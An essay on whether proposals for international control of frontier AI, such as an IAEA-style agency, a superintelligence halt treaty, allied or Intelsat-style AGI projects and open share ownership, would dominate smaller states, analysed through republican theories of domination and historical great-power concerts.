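# Would international control of frontier AI dominate smaller states?

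## What it means for an institution to dominate a state

International control of frontier AI would put the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day under rules, inspectors or laboratories that several states run together. Its supporters give three main reasons. Developers may lose control of a system more capable than the people who oversee it, and the damage would spread beyond the country where it began. Criminals or governments may misuse a model to attack computer networks or design weapons. And one country may get so far ahead that it can set terms for all the others, becoming a hegemon. A country that slows down alone to reduce the first two dangers may only help a rival get that far ahead. Supporters therefore propose joint control by the United States and China, by an international agency or through a shared project.

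Two countries build nearly all of this technology. Segal (2026) calls the field bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 percent. As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best models that anyone may download and run are Chinese and some months behind. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope for an advantage in some part of the industry, such as chips, energy or talent, but Segal doubts that they could ever catch up if AI begins to speed its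 own development. Poorer countries are much further behind. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe compute (the chips and data centres), expertise and rule-making as concentrated in the same few places, so that most of Africa, Asia and Latin America must use systems designed for other places, under standards that others set.

Most states do not host a leading AI laboratory, and they may well also be outside the small group of states with the most power in whatever body comes to control those laboratories. A smaller state here means one that neither hosts a leading developer nor holds a veto in that body. Joint control could free such a state from domination by a single powerful state, or it could leave it dominated by several. Judging which has happened requires an account of what domination is.

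### The kind master

The most developed account comes from republican political philosophy, a tradition that runs from Roman writers through Machiavelli to the contemporary philosophers Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett. Its standard example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is a group of slaves whose master is good-natured and mostly leaves them alone. He could start whipping them tomorrow, and they have no control over that decision. Yet if freedom means that nobody interferes, these slaves are fairly free. They are freer than the slaves of a cruel master, and they become freer still as they learn to read their master's moods and avoid provoking him. Most people find this conclusion hard to accept.

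Pettit holds that people are free to the extent that nobody else has an arbitrary power to interfere in what they do. Domination is the opposite of this freedom. An institution dominates a state, in this sense, when it has the power to interfere in the state's choices and the state lacks adequate control over that power, whether or not the institution uses it. A benevolent institution can therefore still dominate. Domination can be reduced by curbing the institution's power or by making the state less dependent on it.

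The republican tradition has long applied the same idea to whole peoples. An empire can dominate a colony even if it governs lightly and taxes little. In 1769, Joseph Priestley thought the American colonies were in servitude because the power that could take one penny from them could also take their last.

Interference covers more than force. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) counts removing an option, penalising it, or misrepresenting it through deceit, manipulation or a bluffed threat as interference. A body that controlled the supply of AI chips could refuse a country chips for a data centre, punish it for buying them elsewhere, or falsely threaten to do either.

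### Interference, inequality and influence

The kind master dominates without interfering, but it is also possible to interfere without dominating. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her that evening, he obstructs her choice, but he is following her instructions and is accountable to her. A state that admits inspectors under a treaty it helped to write, and can leave on notice, is more like Andrea than like the slaves, though how much more depends on the consequences it would face for leaving.

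Inequality is harder to separate from domination, and philosophers disagree about whether domination requires it. Republicans used to assume that a dominator must be the stronger party. Andreas Schmidt challenged this in 2018 with a case recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). Two equally matched gunslingers live in a lawless place, and either can kill the other by drawing first, so each is at the other's mercy. Lovett was persuaded and dropped unequal power from his definition. Callum Zavos MacRae was not, and argued in 2024 that the complaint against slavery and tyranny was always about unequal status, so the gunslingers cannot make it because they are equals.

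Inequality alone does not amount to domination. An employee who could walk into an equally good job tomorrow has little to fear from a far richer employer. Similarly, a small country has little to fear from a much larger one so long as it can do without what the larger one supplies. It is doubtful whether small countries can do without frontier AI.

Influence changes people's opinion of their options without changing the options themselves. A teacher who shows a pupil a better way to solve an equation changes what the pupil does without dominating the pupil. The same is true of a government institute that publishes alarming test results about a model, provided the results are honest. Other cases are harder to classify. Okolo and Raji argue that the "Brussels Effect", the spread of European Union rules to countries that had no part in making them, compels those countries to conform. Pettit's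 definition of domination requires an ability to interfere intentionally, so it does not obviously apply if companies build one product to the European standard and sell it everywhere, because nobody has aimed at the importing country's choices. Pettit does grant that such structures can make it easier for somebody to dominate others. The definition would apply if the EU could shut a country out of its market for choosing otherwise, and the country had no say in the matter and nowhere else to trade.

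### Rules or a share of control

Whether an institution dominates a state depends largely on whether its power is arbitrary. Predictable power can still be arbitrary, since slaves who can predict their master perfectly are still slaves. An institution can also have discretion without its power being arbitrary. The US Congress gives the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, wide discretion, and this need not take away anyone's freedom as long as the bank is held to a public understanding of its purpose and the means it may use.

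Lovett argues that power stops being arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. To be reliable, the constraint has to hold through a wide range of changes in circumstances, not only while it is convenient. Pettit argues instead that power stops being arbitrary to the extent that the people subject to it control it, directly or through others who answer to them. When the power is a government's, they must share that control equally.

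The two answers differ most sharply on a case that Lovett describes. One group in a society has acquired most of the power and uses it as it likes. The other groups cannot challenge its position, so they ask only that it write its privileges down and let independent judges enforce them impartially. In time the powerful group agrees, because it sees that the rules will favour it anyway. On Lovett's account, domination has decreased. The weaker groups have gained something, since they now know what to expect and no member of the ruling group can exceed the written rules. In 2010 Lovett allowed that even apartheid might cease to be domination in an imaginable world where officials kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would still be oppressive.

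Critics reply that the ruling group still writes and rewrites the code as it sees fit. Binding its individual members may even strengthen its hold as a group. This seems right, and it counts against the claim that rules are enough, but it is compatible with Lovett's more modest position of 2022, that any public constraint on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices may reduce domination. For example, a master has less power once the law forbids him to use the whip, even if it still permits the stocks.

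Some treaties create similar cases. For example, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold a veto that is written into the UN Charter, so every other member knows about it in advance.

Pettit's account has its own problems. A single citizen of a large democracy does not meaningfully control the state, and requiring only a fair share of control makes the definition depend on fairness, a moral notion, when it was supposed to avoid moral notions. Majority rule does not solve the problem either because, as Pettit points out, a permanent minority experiences the majority's state as an alien will. Pettit instead proposes that officials may act only on terms that everyone who accepts the others as equals would join in imposing. A rough test is whether the losers from a particular decision can attribute their loss to bad luck or have reason to see a hostile or partial will behind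 it. A small state that lost one vote in an AI agency might well call it bad luck, but it could hardly do so if the same few governments won every time.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes Pettit's standard checkable for AI governance by asking whether the affected parties can in practice challenge, review and override decisions. One of the cases Rost assesses is the software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Defendants cannot inspect the program or dispute its inputs except through a general appeal, and Rost rates non-domination there as "strained". The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and the ability to override decisions is a lot to require for a single state among nearly two hundred. A more realistic measure for a small state is whether it can contest a decision, obtain reasons, and get the decision changed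 when the reasons are bad.

Pettit's test for non-domination is thus stricter than Lovett's. An AI agency whose leading members did as they pleased would dominate smaller states on both accounts. If the agency always followed published rules, but a few states had written those rules and only they could amend them, it would dominate smaller states on Pettit's account but not on Lovett's. Most of the difficult cases are of this second kind.

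### From persons to states

Pettit argues that the domination of a state matters because of its effect on persons, and he sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such. States behave as agents: they pursue goals, form judgements about their circumstances, and make pledges to which others can hold them. Where citizens control their state, its laws and treaties are also theirs, so an outsider who can block the state's choices at will has taken some of that control away from them. A free people must therefore escape domination both by its own government and by powers abroad. A benevolent colonial administration might protect its subjects from one another, but it would still dominate them because nothing obliges it to remain benevolent.

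Pettit's list of outside powers includes stronger states, multinational corporations, and bodies that states have created by treaty, such as the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, so an agency is not exempt because it is international. Private AI developers also fit the list because, as Segal notes, they could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxation or content moderation.

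Some limits on a state leave its freedom intact. Pettit protects only what he calls sovereign liberties, the choices that every people could exercise at the same time. These exclude attacking a neighbour and adding one-sidedly to a shared harm such as climate change. A ban on training some truly dangerous model might therefore take away nothing that a small state was entitled to, provided the ban applied to everyone and somebody other than its beneficiaries could check what "dangerous" meant. Pettit also distinguishes constraints that a state endorses, as it may by joining a treaty, from constraints that others impose on it. His test of whether individuals have enough protection is whether they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. For states, the test is whether their representatives can talk straight, without anyone being forced to plead or entitled to command. Pettit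 admits that the test for states is less vivid.

The main complication is that a government may dominate the people it speaks for. Giving such a government a seat on an AI council gives its citizens no power. Pettit therefore limits the claim against outside domination to representative states, which can include effective, non-oppressive governments that are not democracies. On this view, giving an oppressive government the same protection could allow it to murder its own people.

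Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, disagrees and argues that people under a bad government still form a collective, with some choices open to them only as a collective. Whoever dominates their state dominates them at least in their constitutive power, the power to found and remake their own political order. Doing good for the oppressed does not excuse an outside power's position, because domination is a standing relation rather than a single act. Gädeke would recognise every state as a member of the international order without ignoring domination inside any of them.

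Gädeke's view has a practical advantage for AI institutions because Pettit's requires someone to decide which governments are representative, and the judges would most likely be the powerful states whose own power is in question. The worry behind Pettit's restriction still applies, though, because a government may gain a vote without its people gaining anything.

### Six questions

Uncontrolled power can arise at several points in an international arrangement, and a small state that is protected at one point may have no protection at another. For frontier AI, there are six questions to ask.

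1. Who writes the rules? Lovett's powerful group kept its position because it drafted the code.
2. Who decides under the rules, once they exist? A state may have a seat and a vote and still never affect an outcome.
3. Whom do the rules bind? Limits that their authors can escape constrain only the others.
4. Who controls access to chips, models and the inspections that verify compliance? Dependence on a supplier gives the supplier power, whatever the treaty provides.
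5. Was consent free? A signature means little if the state's fallback position, what it would have been left with after refusing, was ruinous.
6. What recourse does a state have against a decision that harms it? It needs somewhere to bring the complaint, and someone there with the authority to change the result.

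## The main proposals and the place each gives to smaller states

"International control" can mean two different things. An international body could limit the AI that companies and governments build and check that they comply, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants it does not own. Or it could build the most capable AI itself, own the result and stop others from competing. Most of the detailed proposals follow one of six designs. In two, the body would only restrict AI, in three it would also own it, and the sixth would leave ownership to companies whose shares anyone may buy. None of the six has been implemented, although the shareholding design resembles the present arrangement. For each, a smaller state needs to know who belongs, what the body can do, whom its rules bind, and what happens to a country that stays outside.

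### Limits without ownership

The IAEA is the most common model for international control of AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out an International AI Agency that would write safety and security standards for frontier AI, check that companies follow them, and spread the benefits of AI. Spreading the benefits could mean training people, helping countries build computing infrastructure, and running joint projects for the public good. This role is copied from the IAEA's statute, which requires that agency to promote peaceful nuclear energy as well as ensure that its assistance is not used for military purposes. The International AI Agency would try to make frontier development safe rather than stop it.

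Inspection would develop gradually. Government institutes would first test new models and compare their methods, and governments would agree common standards at summits. The agency would monitor compliance only later, at first by checking what companies had published and running remote cryptographic checks, and eventually by sending auditors into data centres. The IAEA's safeguards also started small, covering only research reactors and small power reactors at first. By Belfield's count, 178 of the 193 UN members now belong to the IAEA.

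This is the mildest of the designs for smaller states, because nearly every country could join and most inspections would take place in the few countries that have frontier data centres. But it has two weaknesses. First, the agency would grow out of a network of AI safety institutes, most of them in the United States and allied countries, so its standards would be well advanced before most governments had any say in them. Second, Belfield would back the agency with a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar exports of advanced chips to states that failed the agency's standards. A country outside the agency would otherwise only miss out on some assistance, but under the treaty a bad inspection report could prevent a country from building an AI industry.

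The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants far tighter limits. Its researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could easily lead to human extinction if anyone builds it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to postpone it, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the proposed ceiling. The treaty would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, but people could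 keep using existing models.

These rules would apply well beyond the leading laboratories. Nobody could keep more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university or small company in a country that has never trained a frontier model might have to admit inspectors.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" might join them there. Scher and colleagues want a small Council because the treaty can respond faster to new techniques if fewer governments have to agree to a change. They expect nearly all other countries to sign, some reluctantly, because of the two leaders' influence. Signatories could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.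 Countries that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of them worked towards superintelligence, it could expect sanctions and visa bans, followed by any other measures the coalition's members chose to disrupt the work.

The treaty would thus bind states that had never accepted it. The argument for this is that a partial halt would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If they are right about the danger, this is a good reason for a ban without exceptions. The ban's leaders would make a sacrifice too, since the United States would give up its technological lead. Pettit could accept such a ban, but not that two governments alone should decide what counts as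 dangerous, when to lift the ban and whom to punish. Scher and colleagues discuss abuse of power, mainly by governments at home, and reply that without a treaty one to ten individuals might end up controlling superintelligence. That is a reason to prefer the treaty to no treaty, but it does not justify leaving these decisions to a council of two governments.

### Projects that would build and own the AI

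Another proposal, presented alongside Belfield's agency, is a partnership in which the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies would train frontier models together. If a leading data centre and its training runs come to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, only the largest companies and richest states will be able to pay, and sharing the expense becomes attractive. The partners would include Britain, some EU and NATO countries, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, along with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security.

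The United States would make the decisions. Belfield considers consensus and voting but expects the United States to reject both, because consensus could deadlock the project and voting could leave the United States outvoted. Allies would hear about decisions in advance and could object or leave. Some have leverage, since the Netherlands makes machines that advanced chip factories need and Taiwan makes the chips. In principle they could start a rival project. But the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China, and Belfield doubts that they could find another protector.

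The project would affect states outside the alliance mainly through the chip market. Manufacturers would sell their best chips to the project first, and eventually perhaps only to the project for a fixed period, after which the older chips would pass to licensed organisations in member states. Outsiders could not buy the equipment to train a frontier model, so nobody would need to ban them from doing so. Belfield would keep China out for fear of espionage. In a footnote on poorer countries, Belfield grants that people who share the risks of AI have a moral claim to share its benefits, but adds that many international agreements are really bargains. Belfield leaves the question of what these countries would bargain with to further research, but suggests the public data that companies use to train their models, and the danger to rich countries if someone misuses AI in a poor one.

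Belfield ranks this project above a private or purely national one for legitimacy, by which he means that people widely accept it as fair and that it spreads the benefits broadly. His ranking does not include a project open to all states. He is probably right that several democracies would be more legitimate than one government or one company, but a country outside the alliance may not see much difference.

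*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project that would give US allies votes and offer other countries written terms. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that built a worldwide satellite network from 1964. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would vote according to their investment, and the United States would hold a majority but need the support of other founders for the largest decisions. Other countries, including China,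 could buy in later. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group because its absence might make China more likely to join, and leaves China out because the United States would presumably refuse to include it.

Forethought itself calls this list "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It defends the choice by arguing that fewer countries can agree faster, and that these nine either already share secrets or have the hard power to make the United States listen. It concedes that a UN-led project would be more legitimate, but thinks it would be less feasible, more prone to stalemate in the Security Council and more likely to require concessions to authoritarian governments. It therefore sees the nine-country project as the alternative to one run by a single country.

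Members would promise not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. A country that did not join could still be "in good standing" if it kept to the same limit and did not attack members, whether by computer or otherwise. It would then receive:

- paid access to some of the project's models, which would stay on the project's own computers;
- the right to trade in AI products;
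- a fraction of the profits and a fair share of newly valuable resources;
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

A country that lost its good standing would lose all of this and be shut out of AI-related trade.

No other design offers outsiders such detailed terms, and they are generous compared with Belfield's footnote. But they leave non-members very dependent on the members, who decide by a two-thirds vote whether a non-member is in good standing. Only members may buy frontier chips or gain influence over the project's decisions. The promise to respect a country's sovereignty is one of the benefits that the country can lose. The conditions would satisfy Lovett better than Pettit, because they are public and fairly specific, but the founders wrote them, judge whether others have met them and can amend them.

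The Intelsat precedent is somewhat reassuring for states left out of early negotiations. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States negotiated first with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia because a small group was quicker, and it expected developing countries to accept its terms easily afterwards. In return for a fast and favourable deal, it promised to renegotiate later. It did so, and under the permanent agreements of 1973 it lost both its majority and its control of the management. Poorer countries also gained from a rule against price discrimination, because when competition later forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, it had to cut them everywhere.

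The reasons the United States was so accommodating are less comforting. It wanted to win developing countries over from the Soviet Union, and it needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them. American interest faded after the Cold War, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The AGI version also promises permanent terms later, by 2045 or within five years of achieving AGI, whichever comes first. By then the project would own machines that could do nearly all paid work, and it might need very little from the countries negotiating with it.

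Some proposals would create a complete monopoly. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. The idea has a precedent in the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations after the Second World War. Under that plan, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for atomic weapons and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The IAEA, which came later, inspected nuclear plants but left them under national control.

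A 2026 proposal, a successor to MAGIC, would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. It would gather most of the world's frontier chips, for both training and running models, in a few secure sites and monitor how states used them. Its executive would have strong powers at first, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled two of western Europe's main industries in the 1950s. Members would use the models for approved purposes, and their quotas of computing power could reflect population and need instead of present wealth. A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off a dangerous project.

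These two provisions would give small members more than Belfield's or Forethought's project would. But in extreme cases the plan relies on individual states firing missiles at data centres, which few states could do. Willing governments, perhaps led by France and Britain, would also announce in advance which kinds of AI development might lead them to intervene, partly to press reluctant countries into joining. A small country would be in a reasonable position if it joined the organisation, but an alarming one if it did not.

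### Shares in place of votes

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that governments could set up anything like this in time. He would leave development to one or more companies, probably American, and open their ownership to investors worldwide. Individuals, pension funds and governments, including those of rival powers, could buy shares, up to perhaps 20 percent for any one country. Existing company law would protect shareholders' property, and wealthy and powerful people in many countries would have a personal reason to defend it.

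Shareholders would have unequal voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, others ten and others a thousand. Anyone could buy one-vote shares, while shares with more votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with the thousand-vote shares going to founders and other important parties. Bostrom mentions that the United States could use the right to buy thousand-vote shares in negotiations, for example to get other countries to join its restrictions on chip exports.

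The host government would also keep its legal authority over the company. It could forbid the sale of a product, halt development or restrict exports, though it would promise not to nationalise the firm or force foreigners to sell their shares. Other governments could exert influence in six ways: voting their shares, regulating AI products at home, suing in American courts if the company neglected a public mission written into its charter, using ordinary diplomacy, invoking any international agreements accompanying the scheme, and, as a last resort, seizing data centres on their own soil. A small, poor country with few shares and no data centre would be left mostly with domestic regulation and diplomacy, which it already has.

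Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. A project owned by the US government would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity. He compares such a project with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The American project scores about 0.96 even if all Americans share in it equally, and worldwide share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and the estimate does not account for some shares carrying a thousand times as many votes as others. Bostrom suggests that charities or governments could buy shares for the poor, but nothing obliges them to. He accepts that a UN-run project would include more people but thinks powerful states would not agree to it.

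The table sets the six designs side by side.

| Design | Who leads it | Main powers | Whom it binds | Terms for states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's inspection agency | Open to nearly all states, starting from existing safety institutes | Sets standards, inspects, spreads benefits | Members and their AI companies | No assistance, and no advanced chips if the companion treaty exists |
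| Scher and colleagues' halt | United States and China | Bans large training runs and some research, monitors chips | Members by treaty, everyone else by pressure | Export controls, then sanctions or disruption |
| Belfield's allied project | United States, after consulting allies and companies | Trains frontier models, has first call on the best chips | Partners by agreement, others through the chip market | Little or no access to the newest chips, benefits undecided |
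| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, with an American majority | Builds and owns AGI, approves other large training runs | Members by treaty, others through the threat of lost trade | Models, trade and profits while in good standing, exclusion otherwise |
| MAGIC and its 2026 successor | Member states | Monopoly on advanced AI, and in the successor most of the world's compute | Members by treaty, others under threat of intervention | No frontier development of their own, though the successor is open to new members |
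| Bostrom's open investment | Shareholders and the host government | Companies build and sell AGI, the host regulates them | The companies, under the host's law | Any country may buy shares and regulate at home |

### Why ownership gives more power over outsiders

An inspection agency can withhold little except its approval. Losing that approval can harm a country, but the dispute is usually about a fact, such as whether a data centre ran a training job above the limit, and a country that believes the inspectors are wrong can let them back in to check again. A body that owns the models has to decide who receives a new one first, at what price and with which abilities removed. No fact settles whether Ghana was entitled to a model for designing medicines in March rather than November. It is much harder to write rules for such decisions, so the owner keeps more discretion than an inspection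 agency does, even if it behaves well.

The owners of most of the projects above would also leave outsiders with nowhere else to get frontier AI, by banning rival training runs or taking first claim on the chips. Bostrom's design avoids this only in the version with several competing companies. In the version with a single company, the host government might hinder the company's competitors and pressure other countries to ban those within their borders.

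The gap between insiders and outsiders would then widen, because a project with a monopoly goes on improving its models while everyone else stays below the limit. Forethought wants its project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is decisively ahead. Each year a country would lose more by being cut off, and the project would be better able to harm it directly, for instance by cyberattack. Forethought's promise not to violate other countries' sovereignty with AI is needed because the project might become able to do so. Under a common ceiling that everyone keeps to, the strongest country's AI cannot get far ahead of the rest, and a small state would lose about as much by refusing an agreement in ten years as it would now.

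There are still good reasons to want a project that owns AI. When a model looks dangerous, a developer with no close rival can stop for several months without being overtaken, which is the main reason Forethought gives for a monopoly. Such a project would also have models and profits to share, unlike a treaty that only restricts AI. A government that badly needs better medicine or cheaper expertise might sensibly prefer a share in Forethought's project to an equal place under Scher and colleagues' ban, even though the share would leave it more dependent than the ban would.

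Restriction is not always the gentler option either. Hatz notes the criticism that plans relying on a club of technologically advanced states to control the supply of chips may deepen the division between rich and poor countries, as critics say the nuclear regime has done. Some technical controls would also give a regulator part of an owner's power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" made up of chip registries, export controls and changes to the chips themselves, including caps on computation, licences that a chip needs to run, and remote shutdown of large clusters. Whoever issued the licences could idle a data centre in another country.

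A treaty that begins by restricting AI may later become a way to develop and own it. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for eventually lifting their ban, including the creation of a cautious, globally monitored project to develop advanced AI. They do not settle who would own that project or what it would owe to countries outside the Executive Council. A small state would have a better chance of getting an answer before it signed the ban than after.

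## Whether rule by several powers is better than rule by one

Most proposals for joint control would replace one ruler with several, such as the two governments leading Scher and colleagues' treaty or the nine founders of Forethought's project. Such groups are clubs, whose members make rules or hold powers that affect outside states. An older term for great powers jointly managing matters that concern everyone is "condominium". A club might dominate outside countries less than a hegemon would, or it might only increase the number of powers that dominate them.

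### Protection from one government's whim

When several powers must agree on a policy, it can't be reversed by one election or by one leader who took offence at a speech, as it can under a hegemon. States outside the group therefore have less to fear from any one leader's temper. Members of a joint AI project would also have reason to watch one another, since each would worry about what its partners might do with the models, and other countries would probably learn some of what they discovered. A threatened state could seek an ally among several governments, rather than having to win over the government that threatens it, as it would under a hegemon.

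Republican theory gives some support to preferring rule by several powers. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, note that some republicans would let people who side with an exposed party control the power over it on its behalf. The protection must hold even if the powerful party's wishes change, and a group of powers can offer this against each member acting alone. If the American government turned against Peru and wanted a joint agency to cut off Peru's supply of chips, China could veto the move, however badly Washington wanted it.

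But that protection depends on China siding with Peru, and China would use its veto in its own interest. If China and the other member both stood to gain from the measure, neither would have a reason to object. Peru cannot instruct either of them, vote them out or demand an explanation, and adding three more governments would not change that. The members' checks on one another help Peru only when a member happens to share its interest.

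### The arithmetic of vetoes

Suppose that powerful states are considering a measure that would harm a small country, and that each state with a veto would block it with probability 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration. If one power rules, the measure passes with probability 0.7. If several rule, it passes only if none of them vetoes it. Assuming they decide independently, the probability of that is 0.7² = 0.49 for two powers and 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17 for five. Five powers would therefore block about five in six harmful measures, even though each is no more likely to block a given measure than the single power would be.

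Other assumptions give very different results.

| Situation | One power | Five powers | Calculation for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful measure, independent vetoes | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.7⁵ |
| Harmful measure, members decide alike half the time | 0.70 | 0.43 | ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.17 |
| Harmful measure, members always decide alike | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| Harmful measure, members share the gains and each blocks with probability 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.95⁵ |
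| Helpful measure, independent vetoes | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.7⁵ |
| Harm by at least one power acting alone, probability 0.1 each | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1 − 0.9⁵ |

The club's advantage over a single hegemon shrinks as its members' interests converge, and it disappears if they always make the same decisions. A club can be worse than a hegemon, because its members can share the proceeds of a harmful measure, and a government that gets a share has less reason to object. If the hegemon would block 30 percent of harmful measures, a club of five powers protects outsiders better only if each member would still block at least 7 percent of them despite its share.

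The leading AI powers plausibly share interests that affect everyone else. Both the United States and China want foreign customers for their models, and neither would want a third country to build a rival or lose control of a dangerous system. Measures on these subjects are the ones outsiders would most want vetoed, but they are also the least likely to be vetoed.

Vetoes also block measures that could help a small country, such as cheap access to models or a binding promise that nobody will use AI to attack its power grid. If each power is as likely to block help as harm, the hegemon passes seventy out of a hundred harmful measures and seventy out of a hundred helpful ones, while the club passes seventeen of each. The small country is better off under the club if the harms it avoids are larger than the benefits it forgoes. Preferring the club is reasonable when the status quo is tolerable,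 but unwise if frontier AI is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, because a club that cannot agree on limits leaves everyone exposed to that danger.

A harmful measure that passes is also hard to remove, because repeal requires unanimous agreement too. At the odds above, it would survive an attempt at repeal 83 percent of the time. Smaller states could ask for expiry dates, so that a sanction lapses unless every member votes to renew it. Any member could then help the sanctioned country by vetoing the renewal.

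A veto over the club's decisions does not stop a member from acting alone. If each of five powers independently has a one in ten chance of harming the small country by acting alone, the chance that at least one will harm it is 41 percent. The club does not create this danger, because its members would be powerful without it, but it reduces the danger only if they promise to act together or not at all.

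### Great powers in concert

Europe tried rule by several powers after Napoleon's defeat. From 1815 Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia managed the continent's disputes through conferences, and France joined in 1818. Historians call the arrangement the Concert of Europe. It had no formal vote, and smaller states attended when the great powers found their presence useful.

Belgium shows what a small country could gain from rule by several powers. When the Belgians rebelled against their Dutch king in 1830, the five powers met in London. Each feared that another would profit, and the other four feared France most, so they recognised Belgium's independence and in 1839 guaranteed its neutrality. A single dominant power might have absorbed it. But the five also settled Belgium's borders and made it give up parts of Limburg and Luxembourg that it wanted to keep.

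Spain fared worse. In 1823 a French army invaded, with the approval of Austria, Prussia and Russia, to restore the Spanish king's absolute power. Britain objected but was not willing to fight France over it, and its objection made no difference.

In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson calls the status these powers acquired "legalised hegemony", in which a few powerful states hold special rights that the law sets down and weaker states recognise, while treating one another roughly as equals. He traces the idea from the Vienna settlement of 1815 to the founding in 1945 of the United Nations, whose Security Council is its best-known form. Equality among the members is thus compatible with sharp inequality between them and everyone else. An AI council could treat each of its members fairly and still give a non-member such as Peru no say in its decisions.

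Putting great-power privilege into law ties the powerful to procedures that others can cite against them, which on Lovett's account reduces domination. But it also turns an advantage that might have faded with their power into a right they can defend long after that power declines. The privilege depends on weaker states recognising it, and they sometimes refuse. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, Brazil led the opposition to an international court on which only the great powers would always have had a judge, and the plan failed.

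### Organised clubs and possible ones

One objection to blaming clubs of states for domination is that states have always been able to combine against a weaker one. If that ability is enough for domination, small states were already dominated before anyone proposed an AI agency, and founding one would not change their position.

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Thomas Simpson, 2017) makes the general form of this argument. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can interfere with him together, though none can do so alone. In one version, the first master is ready to interfere and the other two refuse to join in. The slave is then at the mercy of each of those two, since either could make the interference possible by changing her mind. In another version, all three masters are benevolent. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, because he still has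 reason to flatter them and is protected only by their good will, which Pettit says is never enough.

He gives the example of a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who draws water from a village well where upper-caste villagers might once have attacked him. The Dalit can fight off one attacker but not several. If every villager now sincerely rejects caste, he is in little danger, but only because of what the villagers believe. Anyone who lives among people able to gang up on them is in the same position, including presidents and generals, so nobody can have freedom in Pettit's sense. The argument also applies to Pettit's remedy for state power, which requires that citizens be able to resist their government together. Citizens who can do that can also crush any one of their number.

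Thomas Simpson considers the reply that a dominator must be able to interfere at will, and that someone who needs an unwilling partner's agreement cannot. This has an awkward result for groups that decide unanimously. Suppose four of five members want to punish a small country and the fifth refuses. The four cannot punish it at will, but the fifth can bring about the punishment by changing its mind. On this view, the fifth member alone dominates the country, even though it is protecting it, and the country has reason to stay on good terms with it.

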